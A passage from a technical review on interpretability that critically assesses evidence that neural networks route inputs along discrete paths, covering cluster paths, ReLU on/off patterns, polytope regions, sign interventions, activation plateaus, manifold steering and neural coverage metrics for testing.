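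The colour counts are better evidence. At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path had blue patches, so the path follows the patch even when the patch doesn't match the animal. But the earlier steps of the path add little, because the last cluster alone (1, 0 or 2) distinguishes the three paths.

### Hair colour

In a second experiment, the network sorted photographs of celebrities into five classes: bald, or black, blond, brown or grey hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered three hidden layers and the output scores into five groups each, and varied what the random forest could see:

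| Clusters given to the random forest | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Output layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Three earlier layers only | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 output clusters | 81% |
| 10 output clusters | 88% |
| 15 output clusters | about 90% |

They take the rise from 71% to 81% as a sign that the earlier layers matter. However, the output layer's five scores completely determine the network's answer, so the 71% reflects how much information k-means discarded. The borders between clusters lie halfway between their centres, while the network's answer changes where two scores tie. The earlier clusters may only be restoring some of the lost information.

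It is also unclear whether the last two results depend on the earlier layers. The text reports them for the full path, but the caption of the figure it cites limits them to the output layer. If the caption is right, 15 clusters of output scores predict the answer better than the four-layer path with five clusters per layer.

The paths are more useful for finding groups of images to investigate. Two common paths for blond hair differ only at the first clustered layer. One mostly contains images of women with darker blond hair against warm, earth-toned backgrounds, and includes several brown-haired people the network labelled blond. The other contains images of platinum blondes against black or white backgrounds. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suspect that background colour misled the network. That is plausible, but confirming it would require changing the backgrounds, as Fröhlich and colleagues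 did with the colours of leaves.

### Small changes to the image

Paths changed more easily than answers. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler moved the photographs by up to 5% of their width and height, path agreement fell to 80.6% and accuracy to 91.1%. When they rotated the photographs by 10 degrees without moving them, path agreement was 91.6% and accuracy was 96.3%. Accuracy here seems to mean agreement with the network's answers for the unaltered images, because it is 100% for those images and the network labels only 86% of validation images correctly.

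The paper proposes path agreement as an early warning that a network's representations are drifting. The gap may arise simply because four layers with five clusters each have many more borders than five classes do, so a small change will often cross a cluster border without coming near a class border. A stronger test would check whether the images whose paths changed are the ones the network gets wrong after a slightly larger shift.

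They also used rare paths to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on faces. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the method averaged 0.97 for each of three networks. The best of three other methods scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79 on those networks.

For this task, however, they used a different kind of path. They reduced each layer's activations to six statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and gave an input a special mark at any layer where its statistics were unlikely. An unusual mean could therefore get an input flagged as unfamiliar even if the sequence of clusters carried no information. They also tuned the number of clusters on images from a collection that supplies one of the test sets of unfamiliar inputs. A comparison with a detector that uses the same statistics but ignores the sequence would show what the path adds.

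### How few paths a vision transformer uses

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They used 20 clusters at each of three blocks and 100 at the output, which allows 20³ × 100 = 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 of these (3.6%) occurred. They conclude that the network concentrates on a small fraction of the possible paths.

The study used about 150,000 images, so at most 19% of the possible paths could have appeared, which limits this comparison. Assigning images to paths at random would have produced about 137,000 different paths, and the images share paths far more than that. But random assignment is a weak baseline because each block computes its representation from the previous one. Clusters in successive blocks would therefore be linked even in an untrained network.

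The 1,000 most common paths cover only 47% of the images, and the other 27,712 paths average fewer than three images each. A reader would need to look at thousands of paths to understand the typical image.

To name the clusters, they showed the language model gpt-4o-mini groups of images whose paths differed at one layer. It returned labels such as "Cool blue hues" for the first block and "Arched scorpion silhouettes" for the output. The labels often fit the pictures, but they had prompted the model to name the visual motif that best distinguished each group, so it would probably find one for many random groups too. Mixing in random groups of the same size would show how often that happens.

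### What on/off states reveal about the class

Activations can also be made discrete without clustering, by recording only whether each unit is on or off. Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, measured how much these on/off states revealed about the class. They trained plain ReLU networks of various sizes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

They first measured how varied the patterns of one class are at each layer. If pᵢ is the share of the class's images that have pattern i, the perplexity is

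exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is 1 if all the images have the same pattern, 2 if they divide equally between two patterns, and equal to the number of images if each has its own. Each class had about 1,000 test images. In networks with enough layers and units, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the later ones, with a sharp drop in between.

The pattern in an early layer therefore mainly identifies the individual image, and the pattern in a late layer mainly identifies its class. Neither resembles a branch that sorts inputs into meaningful cases. Such cases could appear only in the few layers in between, where some images share a pattern but each class still has several.

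The result for the late layers also fits with neural collapse. If the representations of a class converge towards one point, they switch on the same units, except for units very close to their thresholds. Finding one pattern per class is then another sign of class separation and adds no separate evidence that the network follows a program.

Davel and colleagues next turned each unit into a small classifier. Suppose 90% of boots and 10% of shirts switch a unit on. The odds of a boot rather than a shirt then go up by a factor of nine if the unit is on, and down by the same factor if it is off. The researchers multiplied such estimates over all the units in a layer, treating the units as independent, and picked the most probable class.

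This classifier had three versions. The discrete version used only the units' on/off states. The continuous version used z, the input to a unit's ReLU, and compared it with the usual range of z for each class. The combined version used z for units that were on and only the state for units that were off.

In a network with six hidden layers of 100 units, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the combined classifier was the most accurate of the three in the first layer. In the later layers, all three performed almost equally well, and about as well as the network itself. The magnitudes in late layers therefore add almost nothing to the on/off states for predicting the class. This partly justifies discarding magnitudes, but only in late layers and only for predicting the class.

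An extended version of *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* repeats the comparison with sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Counting a unit as on when its output was above 0.5 still gave an accurate discrete classifier, but the continuous one did slightly better in the deeper layers. The discrete classifier also did much worse in narrow ReLU networks, so on/off states seem to be enough only when there are many units to combine.

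The work also gives a reason why units come to respond to groups of similar inputs. For one input, training changes the weight from unit k to unit j in the next layer in proportion to

a_k · Σ_p (product of the weights along p) · (error at the end of p).

Here a_k is unit k's activation, and p runs over the chains of connected units from unit j to the output. A chain counts only if all its hidden units are on. Every chain includes j, so an input that leaves j off has no effect on the weights into j. The on/off states select which inputs train a unit, and the continuous values determine how its weights change. The formula doesn't guarantee that the selected inputs share anything a person would recognise.

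### Three tests of the polytope lens

Black and colleagues studied on/off patterns in larger networks, mainly InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small. Linear regions are also called polytopes, so they named their approach the polytope lens. They derived three predictions from it and tested each.

The researchers expected small groups of neighbouring regions to have a single meaning, even where individual units have several. To test this, they clustered inputs with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense areas and can leave points unassigned. They used activations in one analysis and spline codes in another, measuring the distance between two codes as the number of units whose states differed. The code clusters included one for "http" and "https" in an early layer of GPT2-small, and one for groups of patients in medical trials in a later layer.

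The researchers judged that most of the activation clusters had one meaning, but they did this by reading examples, and some of the meanings were vague. For instance, they weren't sure what united a cluster that mostly held words before commas.

In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that almost any theory predicts such clusters, since a network that treats similar inputs alike will probably represent them close together. A more surprising result would be that inputs' positions along a single direction with several meanings fall into meaningful groups. Black and colleagues themselves expect that any algorithm will find clusters with one meaning if it groups points that are close enough. The result therefore supports the idea that nearby activations have similar meanings, but doesn't show that the borders between regions matter.

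The borders were the subject of the next test. Black and colleagues predicted that they would lie more densely between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For two activation vectors a and b, they measured

density = (number of units whose state differs)/‖a − b‖,

where the lower part is the ordinary distance between the vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew towards the output. It was absent in an untrained network, so training had produced it.

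Dividing by distance may not fully remove the effect of distance, though. Suppose all the borders pass through the origin in random directions, and all the vectors have the same length. The number of borders between two vectors is then proportional to the angle between them, while the distance grows more slowly than the angle. Two vectors 90 degrees apart would have about 6% more borders per unit of distance than two that are 60 degrees apart. Training moves images of different classes apart, so it could create a small difference in density even if the directions of the borders stayed random. Comparing pairs of images at equal distances and angles would test this.

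The last prediction was that if region borders mark where a direction's meaning stops being reliable, scaling an activation vector should change the network's answer where the borders are dense. When Black and colleagues shortened activation vectors, the density of borders peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. This peak appeared in every direction they tried, including random noise, but not in an untrained network. When they lengthened the vectors, the answer often changed in areas with few borders. They concluded that the borders mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

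The same discussion raised a problem for language models. A transformer rescales its activation vector to roughly a standard length before each layer processes it. This leaves the direction unchanged but could move the vector into a different region, so training may favour storing meaning in directions. The researchers agreed this was reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. For example, if every border passed through the origin, the regions would be cones, and rescaling would never move a vector out of one.

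Another reader asked how regions could help combine features, such as "duck" and "taken on a sunny day". Directions can be added together, but a cluster gives the whole combination one label, so sunny ducks, sunny cats and ducks in the rain may all need their own clusters. Ten independent yes/no traits need ten directions but up to 1,024 clusters. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which amounts to allowing only one active feature at a time. They suggested looking for directions in the space of spline codes, but expected those directions to interact. In the paper, they say they aren't sure the lens's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

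### Paths without branches

The most serious objection to cluster paths is that k-means would find them even where nothing branches. Take a "network" that receives a number x, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and has two layers. The first outputs x and the second squares it. Two clusters per layer allow four paths, and k-means produces these:

| Input | Path | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0.50 | 1→1 | 50% |
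| x from 0.50 to 0.64 | 2→1 | 14% |
| x above 0.64 | 2→2 | 36% |

A diagram of these flows would show two main routes and a thin one for unusual cases. If inputs are classified by whether x exceeds 0.7, purity is 0.94. But the calculation is smooth, and 0.49 and 0.51 fall on different paths only because k-means has to place a boundary somewhere.

*Clustering without clusters* (2026) warns about the same problem in recordings of brain activity, where criteria for choosing clusters can make continuous change look like a series of discrete states. The paper compares k-means with HDBSCAN, which can return one cluster or none. It runs HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data to see whether separate groups emerge or only a single core that shrinks.

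K-means and HDBSCAN can give very different results on language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each sentence of a model's reasoning by 2,880 numbers and sorts the sentences into 12 clusters with k-means. HDBSCAN labelled 77.1% of the same sentences as noise, meaning they belonged to no dense group. This is a reason not to treat the 12 clusters as natural categories, though it doesn't prove they are unreal, because density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The study uses the clusters only as numbered groups in its quantitative analysis.

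*Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) uses HDBSCAN to divide layers into specialised parts, and leaves a layer whole if HDBSCAN finds no clusters in it. The cluster-path method could do the same. Kroeger and Bindschaedler rejected density-based clustering as too computationally demanding for the vision transformer, but this reason is much weaker for the hair network, where they clustered only 10,000 images.

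As with on/off patterns, the baseline is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews many methods that give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends running the whole analysis on such networks for comparison. For cluster paths, this would mean clustering the activations of several untrained networks and computing the same scores. In the coloured-patch experiment, red and blue images might fall into different clusters even with random weights.

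Shuffling the labels would be too easy a test of purity, because similar images tend to fall into the same cluster in almost any network. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a physical quantity across positions destroys its smoothness, so any smooth quantity passes the test. The study instead compares each trained network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those networks' results.

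Another problem is that the analyst's choices favour settings that score well. Kroeger and Bindschaedler pick the smallest number of clusters at which faithfulness levels off, and they start at the first hidden layer whose activations correlate with class separation. In the coloured-patch experiment, they chose three clusters for the last layer after trying several numbers and noticing a third group. These are sensible ways to find a readable path, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler also used a single random seed. Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting results on another, over several seeds, would show how much the results depend on these choices.

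*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained a small model to compress a language model's hidden states into a form that predicts how they develop. Clusters of the compressed states gave stable, readable sequences, such as the phases of solving a maths problem. Clustering the raw hidden states in the same way gave sequences that switched constantly, so clustering that layer doesn't always produce orderly sequences. The compression itself may have created the stability, though, because slowly changing states are easier to predict.

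Late clusters may also add little information beyond the network's output. The 78% faithfulness of the hair network's earlier layers doesn't rule this out, because those layers include the last hidden one, from which the output layer computes its scores. Reporting faithfulness for each layer, alongside how well a linear probe on that layer predicts the network's answer, would help. If the clusters predict the answer less well than the probe does, they are a coarser summary of the separation the probe already measures.

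None of these comparisons would show that a network uses the clusters. Randomising the patch colours established only that the colour in the image was a cause. None of the studies in the table below moved an input's activations from one cluster to another to see whether the output changed accordingly.

| Study | Could find no groups | Untrained comparison | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
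| *PathFinder* | No | No | No |
| Kroeger and Bindschaedler | No | No | No |
| Davel and colleagues | Did not cluster | No, but tracked early training | No |
| Black and colleagues | Yes | For border density and scaling | Scaling only |

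## Experiments that intervene on activations

A path can predict a network's output without helping to produce it, like the unused variable added to the five-line program in the first section. To find out whether a path helps produce the output, the experimenter has to intervene by changing the path partway through a run and checking whether the output changes.

Changing the input, as in the coloured-patch experiment, doesn't settle the question, because a new input usually changes the path and the values together.

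### A clean test

A clean test changes the on/off states while holding the magnitudes fixed, and then does the reverse. We can try this by hand on the XOR network. On the input (1,1), both units are on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output h1 − 2·h2 is 0, which means class 0. If we force h2 off without changing the input to its ReLU, the output becomes 2 and the class changes. If we keep both units on but lower the sum of the inputs from 2 to 1.2, the output rises to 0.8 and the class also changes. In this network, both the path and the values help cause the answer.

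In an ordinary ReLU unit, a single number z sets both the on/off state and the value. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) separates them using two networks that have the same layout but their own weights. One network determines which units are on, and the other multiplies its values by those on/off states. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that networks can learn the on/off states and the weights separately and still do well on new data. They concluded that the on/off states hold almost all the information that a ReLU network learns. Disturbing a network that was trained in the usual way tests this more directly.

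### Flipping signs and scrambling magnitudes

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, tested the effects of signs and magnitudes separately in image classifiers. They write each activation as a sign times a magnitude. With smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, a unit that is nearly off has a small negative output, so its sign can represent its on/off state. In one experiment, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen units in every hidden layer and kept the magnitudes. In the other, they replaced the magnitudes with random numbers and fixed every unit's sign to its value in the undisturbed run.

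Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance, about 10%, in all eight combinations of two architectures and four activation functions. With every magnitude replaced, a ResNet-18 still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On photographs of house numbers, the same replacement reduced the accuracy of plain feedforward networks by about 2 percentage points with tanh units (whose output runs from −1 to 1) and by 32 to 36 points with ReLU, GELU and SiLU.

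This suggests that signs matter far more than magnitudes, but the two experiments aren't equally severe. Damage from flipped signs builds up from layer to layer, whereas the experiment with random magnitudes restores the signs at every layer. Within a single layer, the two disturbances are about the same size. Flipping a random 20% of a vector's signs leaves it with a cosine of 0.6 to the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. Replacing all the magnitudes leaves a cosine of about 0.64, if the original magnitudes have the same distribution as the random ones. Göring and colleagues restored the signs on purpose, because random magnitudes would otherwise change later signs and the test would no longer isolate the magnitudes. A fairer comparison would disturb one layer and let both kinds of damage spread.

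The repair also limits what the high accuracy shows about paths. If every magnitude in the last hidden layer is random and every sign there is forced to be correct, what the earlier layers computed no longer matters. The experiment therefore shows that the last layer's signs are enough to identify the class, which Davel and colleagues had already found for late layers by prediction alone.

Another problem is that flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's activation doesn't switch the unit on or off. By the paper's definition, a flip turns an activation of 3 into −3, which no ReLU unit can output, and an activation of zero stays at zero.

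Göring and colleagues also intervened on training by penalizing a network when images of the same class produced similar on/off patterns. A feedforward network with SiLU units still fitted 97% of its training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with about 83% for a network of the same size trained normally. Shared patterns therefore seem to help a network classify new images, although the penalty may have damaged something else that occurs alongside them.

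A similar result holds in language models for a different kind of sign. A transformer's layers add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) corrupted a word in a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored only the original signs of the residual stream at one early layer. The median share of the lost probability that this recovered was between 94% and 100% in each of eight models, while random signs made the right answer even less likely.

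However, the residual stream has no units that switch on and off, so a sign shows only which side of zero a coordinate lies on. The result may just mean that signs preserve most of a vector's direction. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, setting all their magnitudes to 1 and keeping their signs gives a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original. Nalagatla and colleagues could also suppress a concept by flipping its signs, but they had to flip roughly 200 to 500 dimensions. That looks more like pushing a vector in some direction than like taking a different branch.

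### An apparent if/else in GPT-2 Small

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) describes something more like a branch in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Each of the model's 12 layers contains an MLP block, which passes every token separately through 3,072 GELU units. Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and fitted the best linear map from each block's input to its output. Tokens that this map fits poorly are those that need the block's nonlinear processing. Balogh then looked for units that behave differently on those tokens, counting a unit as on if its output is above 0.1.

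In the last layer, seven units are on for most tokens but usually off for the ones that need the most nonlinear processing. Another unit, N2123, does the opposite. Balogh calls N2123 an exception handler and describes the seven as a committee whose agreement means no special processing is needed.

| How many of the seven are on | Tokens | N2123 on | Size of the block's output | Rise in perplexity without the block |
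|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,358 | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 19,131 | 83.6% | 155.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 19,142 | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 26,189 | 24.4% | 102.4 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 53,042 | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 95,267 | 4.5% | 82.3 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 146,070 | 1.4% | 76.2 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 129,513 | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

For the last column, Balogh set the block's whole output to zero for the tokens in each row and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The block matters most when none of the seven units is on. Balogh suggests that the model could skip the block when all seven are on, but zeroing its output in that case raised perplexity by 10.1%, which is not negligible.

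This intervention doesn't test whether the eight units control anything, because Balogh removed the entire block and used the on/off pattern only to sort the tokens. Balogh also ran a direct test by switching N2123 itself. Forcing the unit off changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every row, and forcing it on when the seven agreed had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that N2123 is "diagnostic, not causal". It resembles the unused variable in the five-line program. One unit among 3,072 may rarely matter alone, so switching all eight together would be a stronger test.

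#### Random units and an untrained network

To test whether any eight units would give a table like this, Balogh drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven units that are often on and one that is rarely on. N2123's rate falls by 94 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the largest fall in any random set was 53.5 points. In an untrained GPT-2 Small, N2123 was on for about 78% of tokens and the block's output had the same size, regardless of how many of the other seven units were on.

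Both controls are weaker than they seem. Balogh picked the real units from 3,072 because they differed so much between easy and difficult tokens, but the random sets were not selected this way. In the untrained network, unit 2123 is also arbitrary, so a fair control would repeat the whole search there and report the best set it finds.

The tests on larger models have the same weakness. Balogh found no such arrangement in GPT-2 Medium and a much weaker one in GPT-2 Large, but the consensus tables for those models use the unit numbers from GPT-2 Small, which refer to unrelated units in the larger models. Medium and Large could contain a similar arrangement in other units. Balogh also suggests that only small models may need sharp switching, because they lack the width for smoother alternatives. The evidence so far comes from one small model, and Balogh finds the arrangement in only half of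 its layers.

#### How hard the if/else is

Balogh describes the relation between N2123 and the seven as "a hard IF/ELSE", because each pair is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive. The paper's counts don't support this. N2123 is on for 11.3% of the 500,000 tokens, or about 56,500. N2, one of the seven, is also on for 18,259 of those, about a third. Across all seven, the share ranges from 15% to 40%.

The exclusivity figures are so high because they divide the overlap by the number of tokens for which either unit is on, and N2 is on for 78% of all tokens. Two unrelated units with the same firing rates would score 89%, compared with 95.7% for N2123 and N2. The two units have a strong tendency to fire on different tokens, but N2 is still active for 32% of N2123's firings, compared with the 78% expected by chance.

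The table also shows that N2123 does not follow a hard if/else, which would make its rate drop from about 100% to about 0% at a single row. The rate declines over several rows and is still 56.5% with two of the seven on. Only about 19% of N2123's firings occur when all seven are off, based on multiplying the rates by the token counts.

The units don't have two clear levels either. When Balogh raised the threshold for "on" from 0.1 to 1.0, the average firing rate of the seven units fell from 74.5% to 23.4%, so their outputs lie between those thresholds about half of the time.

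Balogh also measured how much information the on/off states discard, using a mostly different set of eight units. On/off states identified the quarter of tokens that need the most nonlinear processing with 79.2% accuracy, and continuous values with 78.8%, so discarding the magnitudes did not reduce accuracy. Always answering "no" would score 75%, so neither version predicts this very well. Continuous values were better at predicting the size of the block's output, with an R-squared (the share of the variation explained) of 0.36 against 0.22. Balogh calls the combination binary routing of continuous signals. Predictions can't establish that the on/off states do any routing, but these show that magnitudes carry information about how much the block adds.

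### Stable regions in language models

Many units together might act as a branch even if no single unit does. Several researchers have tested for this by moving a language model's whole activation vector in small steps and checking whether the output changes gradually or suddenly.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, took the activation vector near the start of GPT-2 Small for a 10-token text, turned it in a random direction, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. In their example, the probabilities barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. They call this flat zone an activation plateau. When they started from randomly drawn vectors instead of one produced by text, they found no plateau.

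They explain this with superposition, since a network that ignores small disturbances would stop interference between features from building up. A reader of the report replied that a model without superposition could give the same results, as long as it represents features as directions and works correctly. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't require that particular theory but still thought they required some kind of error correction.

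They also found that turning a vector towards another real activation changed the output sooner than turning it in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later introduced a better baseline for such comparisons. Heimersheim now thinks the old baseline may explain much of the difference, though this correction doesn't concern the plateaus.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They used five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The procedure has four steps:

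1. Choose two prompts A and B, and record their activation vectors after the first layer at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompt A, but replace that vector with A + α(B − A), where α is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Measure how far the final layer's representation has moved from its normal value for A.
4. Repeat for 50 values of α.

Janiak and colleagues compared two prompts about a house at the end of a street that differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". As the activation moved from one prompt's value to the other's in the smallest Qwen2 model, the output barely changed at first, changed sharply near the middle, and then barely changed again. They conclude that the two activations lie in different stable regions with a sharp border between them. For a pair that ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which they interpret as movement within one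 region.

They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

The straight lines are harder to interpret than the jumps because Janiak and colleagues divide each curve by its final height. A straight line could mean a tiny change within one region, as they assume for "mist" and "dust", or a large, steady change with no regions, as they assume for untrained models. Reporting the undivided distances would distinguish these cases.

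Stable regions seem to be much larger than the linear regions that on/off patterns define. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign while the output crossed a single border. That count compares only the two ends of the route, so it doesn't show whether the units switched gradually or all at the border.

Shinkle (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, reproduced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large and examined the border between them. In most layers, the number of units that switched on or off relative to the distance moved rose moderately at the border. This fits Black and colleagues' finding that on/off borders are denser between classes than within them. Some pairs of prompts had no plateau, and their switching didn't rise anywhere.

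To find the cause of the plateaus, Shinkle also held the output of every MLP block at its average along the route, which removed the plateaus completely. Doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without the usual rescaling of activations before each block, although that version originally had the rescaling.

The plateaus grew flatter and the borders sharper with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. This can happen without an abrupt change in any single layer. Suppose each layer replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 3x² − 2x³, a gentle S-shaped curve that lowers values below 0.5 and raises values above it. One layer turns 0.4 into 0.35 and 0.6 into 0.65. After six layers, 0.4 has become 0.002 and 0.6 has become 0.998. Together, the layers act almost like a branch at x = 0.5, but the program contains no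 if-statement, and it would be misleading to attribute the choice of path to any one layer.

### Steering a model smoothly

Researchers can also change a model's output gradually, which is called steering. The usual method adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations, moving them in a straight line. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, have compared this with moving them along curves.

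In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven resulting points, which lay roughly in a circle. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points on a route from one day to another.

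Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight lines, which cut through the inside of the circle, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the most probable answer was sometimes not a day. Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the outputs differed from the model's normal outputs along each route. The total was 0.34 on the curves and 0.93 on the straight lines. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios.

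They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would move it smoothly from one day to another. The route they found followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did, so the curve seems to be more than a convenient way to draw the data.

In another experiment, they trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Moving the activations along a fitted curve made the car slide smoothly up the hill in the predicted images. Moving them in a straight line between the same end points produced blurred images and then a jump. They also report that the network's estimate of the car's position changed smoothly, but they calculated that estimate from the distance between the activation and the average activation at each position. The estimate would change smoothly along the curve whatever the network did with the activation,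 so the images are the better evidence.

Steering can also change one property without changing another. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model a long random walk over words arranged on a hidden 5 × 5 grid. They could steer its predictions up and down the grid without moving them sideways. Two coordinates describe this behaviour, whereas a list of discrete states would need 25 entries.

An outside researcher has reproduced most of an earlier Goodfire study of this kind. In *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B reads hundreds of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and predicts the next one. Steering along a fitted curve shifted the average of the model's predictions and left their spread almost unchanged, while steering in a straight line increased the spread. The researcher couldn't reproduce one set of figures, on how well linear probes can be interpolated,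 even with the original code.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) says that steering along a straight line works well when the model represents the concept in a straight line. It also compares curves and other shapes in activation space to a program's data structures. This comparison is close to the state analogy from the first section, since steering along a curve resembles changing a variable's value more than taking a different branch.

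### How regions and smooth steering fit together

In the stable-region experiments, outputs stayed constant within a region and jumped at its edge, while in the steering experiments they changed gradually. The depth of the intervention may explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues changed activations after the first layer, so the remaining layers could sharpen the change. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32. Shinkle found that plateaus grow with the number of layers that follow, so only weak plateaus would be expected that late in a model.

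The experiments also differed in whether the thing they varied can change gradually. A car's position on a hill can, but there is no natural halfway point between the words "very" and "in". A model could respond gradually to a change of position and abruptly to a change of word, just as an ordinary program can contain both arithmetic and if-statements.

The weekday results may reflect both a continuous scale and stable regions. The output could pass through the days in the right order even if each day had its own stable region, as long as the curve crossed the regions in that order. The jumps along the straight lines also look like borders between regions. One could test this by measuring how fast the output changes at each point on the curve. Peaks halfway between neighbouring days would indicate regions, and a constant rate would indicate a continuous scale. Repeating the measurement at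 several depths would show whether the peaks are sharper when more layers follow.

Graded effects are consistent with the exact result about activation patterns, which already implies a continuous output. But they limit the more ambitious claim that a short list of discrete steps explains what a network does. Where a halfway activation gives a sensible halfway output, any such list, including a cluster path, has to divide a continuous scale at arbitrary points.

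Stable regions support the path reading better than clusters do, because the network's output changes sharply at their borders. As steps in a path, they would also be much coarser than on/off patterns. But none of these studies shows that a model passes through a sequence of such regions on the way to its answer. The regions show only how the final output depends on one early activation, so they are evidence for one branch at most.

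## Evidence from software testing

Software testers can't try every possible input to a program or a network, so they need a way to measure how much of it their tests have exercised. They took up the path analogy for this purpose. If activation patterns work like program paths, tests that reach new patterns should uncover mistakes that other tests miss. Researchers can check this by counting wrong answers.

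### Code coverage and its neural counterparts

Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has run. In the five-line program from the first section, the input 3 skips line 3 and runs the other four lines, which is 80% statement coverage. The input −3 runs all five lines but takes only one of the two branches at line 2, so full branch coverage needs both inputs. High coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but a line that no test has run could contain any mistake.

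In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced a counterpart for networks, neuron coverage, with their testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold, often zero, on at least one test. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, describe it as a variant of statement coverage, and they also review several finer criteria:

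- Multisection coverage divides the range of activations that each unit had on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Top-k coverage counts the units that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a unit above or below its range on the training data.

Guidance for the most critical aviation software includes a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For the decision "((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)", the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. To test a > 3, a tester could keep b at 1 and c at 5, then run a = 2, which makes the decision false, and a = 4, which makes it true.

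*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) adapted this rule by treating each unit as a decision and the units in the previous layer as its conditions. Under its sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a pair of units in neighbouring layers if both units switch on or off between the tests and no other unit in the earlier layer does.

The XOR network shows how much these criteria differ. In the table, multisection coverage uses two sections per unit, and a unit that receives exactly zero counts as off. For sign-sign coverage, the decision is whether the output exceeds 0.5.

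| Criterion | (1,1) only | (0,0) and (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multisection coverage | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Top-1 coverage | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Patterns reached, out of three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose training had gone slightly wrong and the output was 0.4·h1 − 0.8·h2. The network would still classify (0,0) and (1,1) correctly, but it would output 0.4 for (0,1) and misclassify it. Those two tests can therefore reach full neuron and multisection coverage without revealing the mistake, but tests that reach all three patterns would reveal it. Top-1 coverage can't exceed 50% in this network because h2 is never larger than h1.

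Sign-sign coverage is meant to show that one unit's switch independently affects another's, but it doesn't hold the magnitudes of other units' activations fixed. In an example from *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a unit in the first hidden layer switches off between two inputs, and a unit in the next layer goes from receiving 0.8 to receiving −14. The pair of units counts as covered. But the whole −14 comes from a third unit, whose activation rises from 0 to 2, which doesn't count as a change under the criterion. If the first unit had kept its old value, the later unit would have received −13.2 and still switched off.

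### Searching for new patterns

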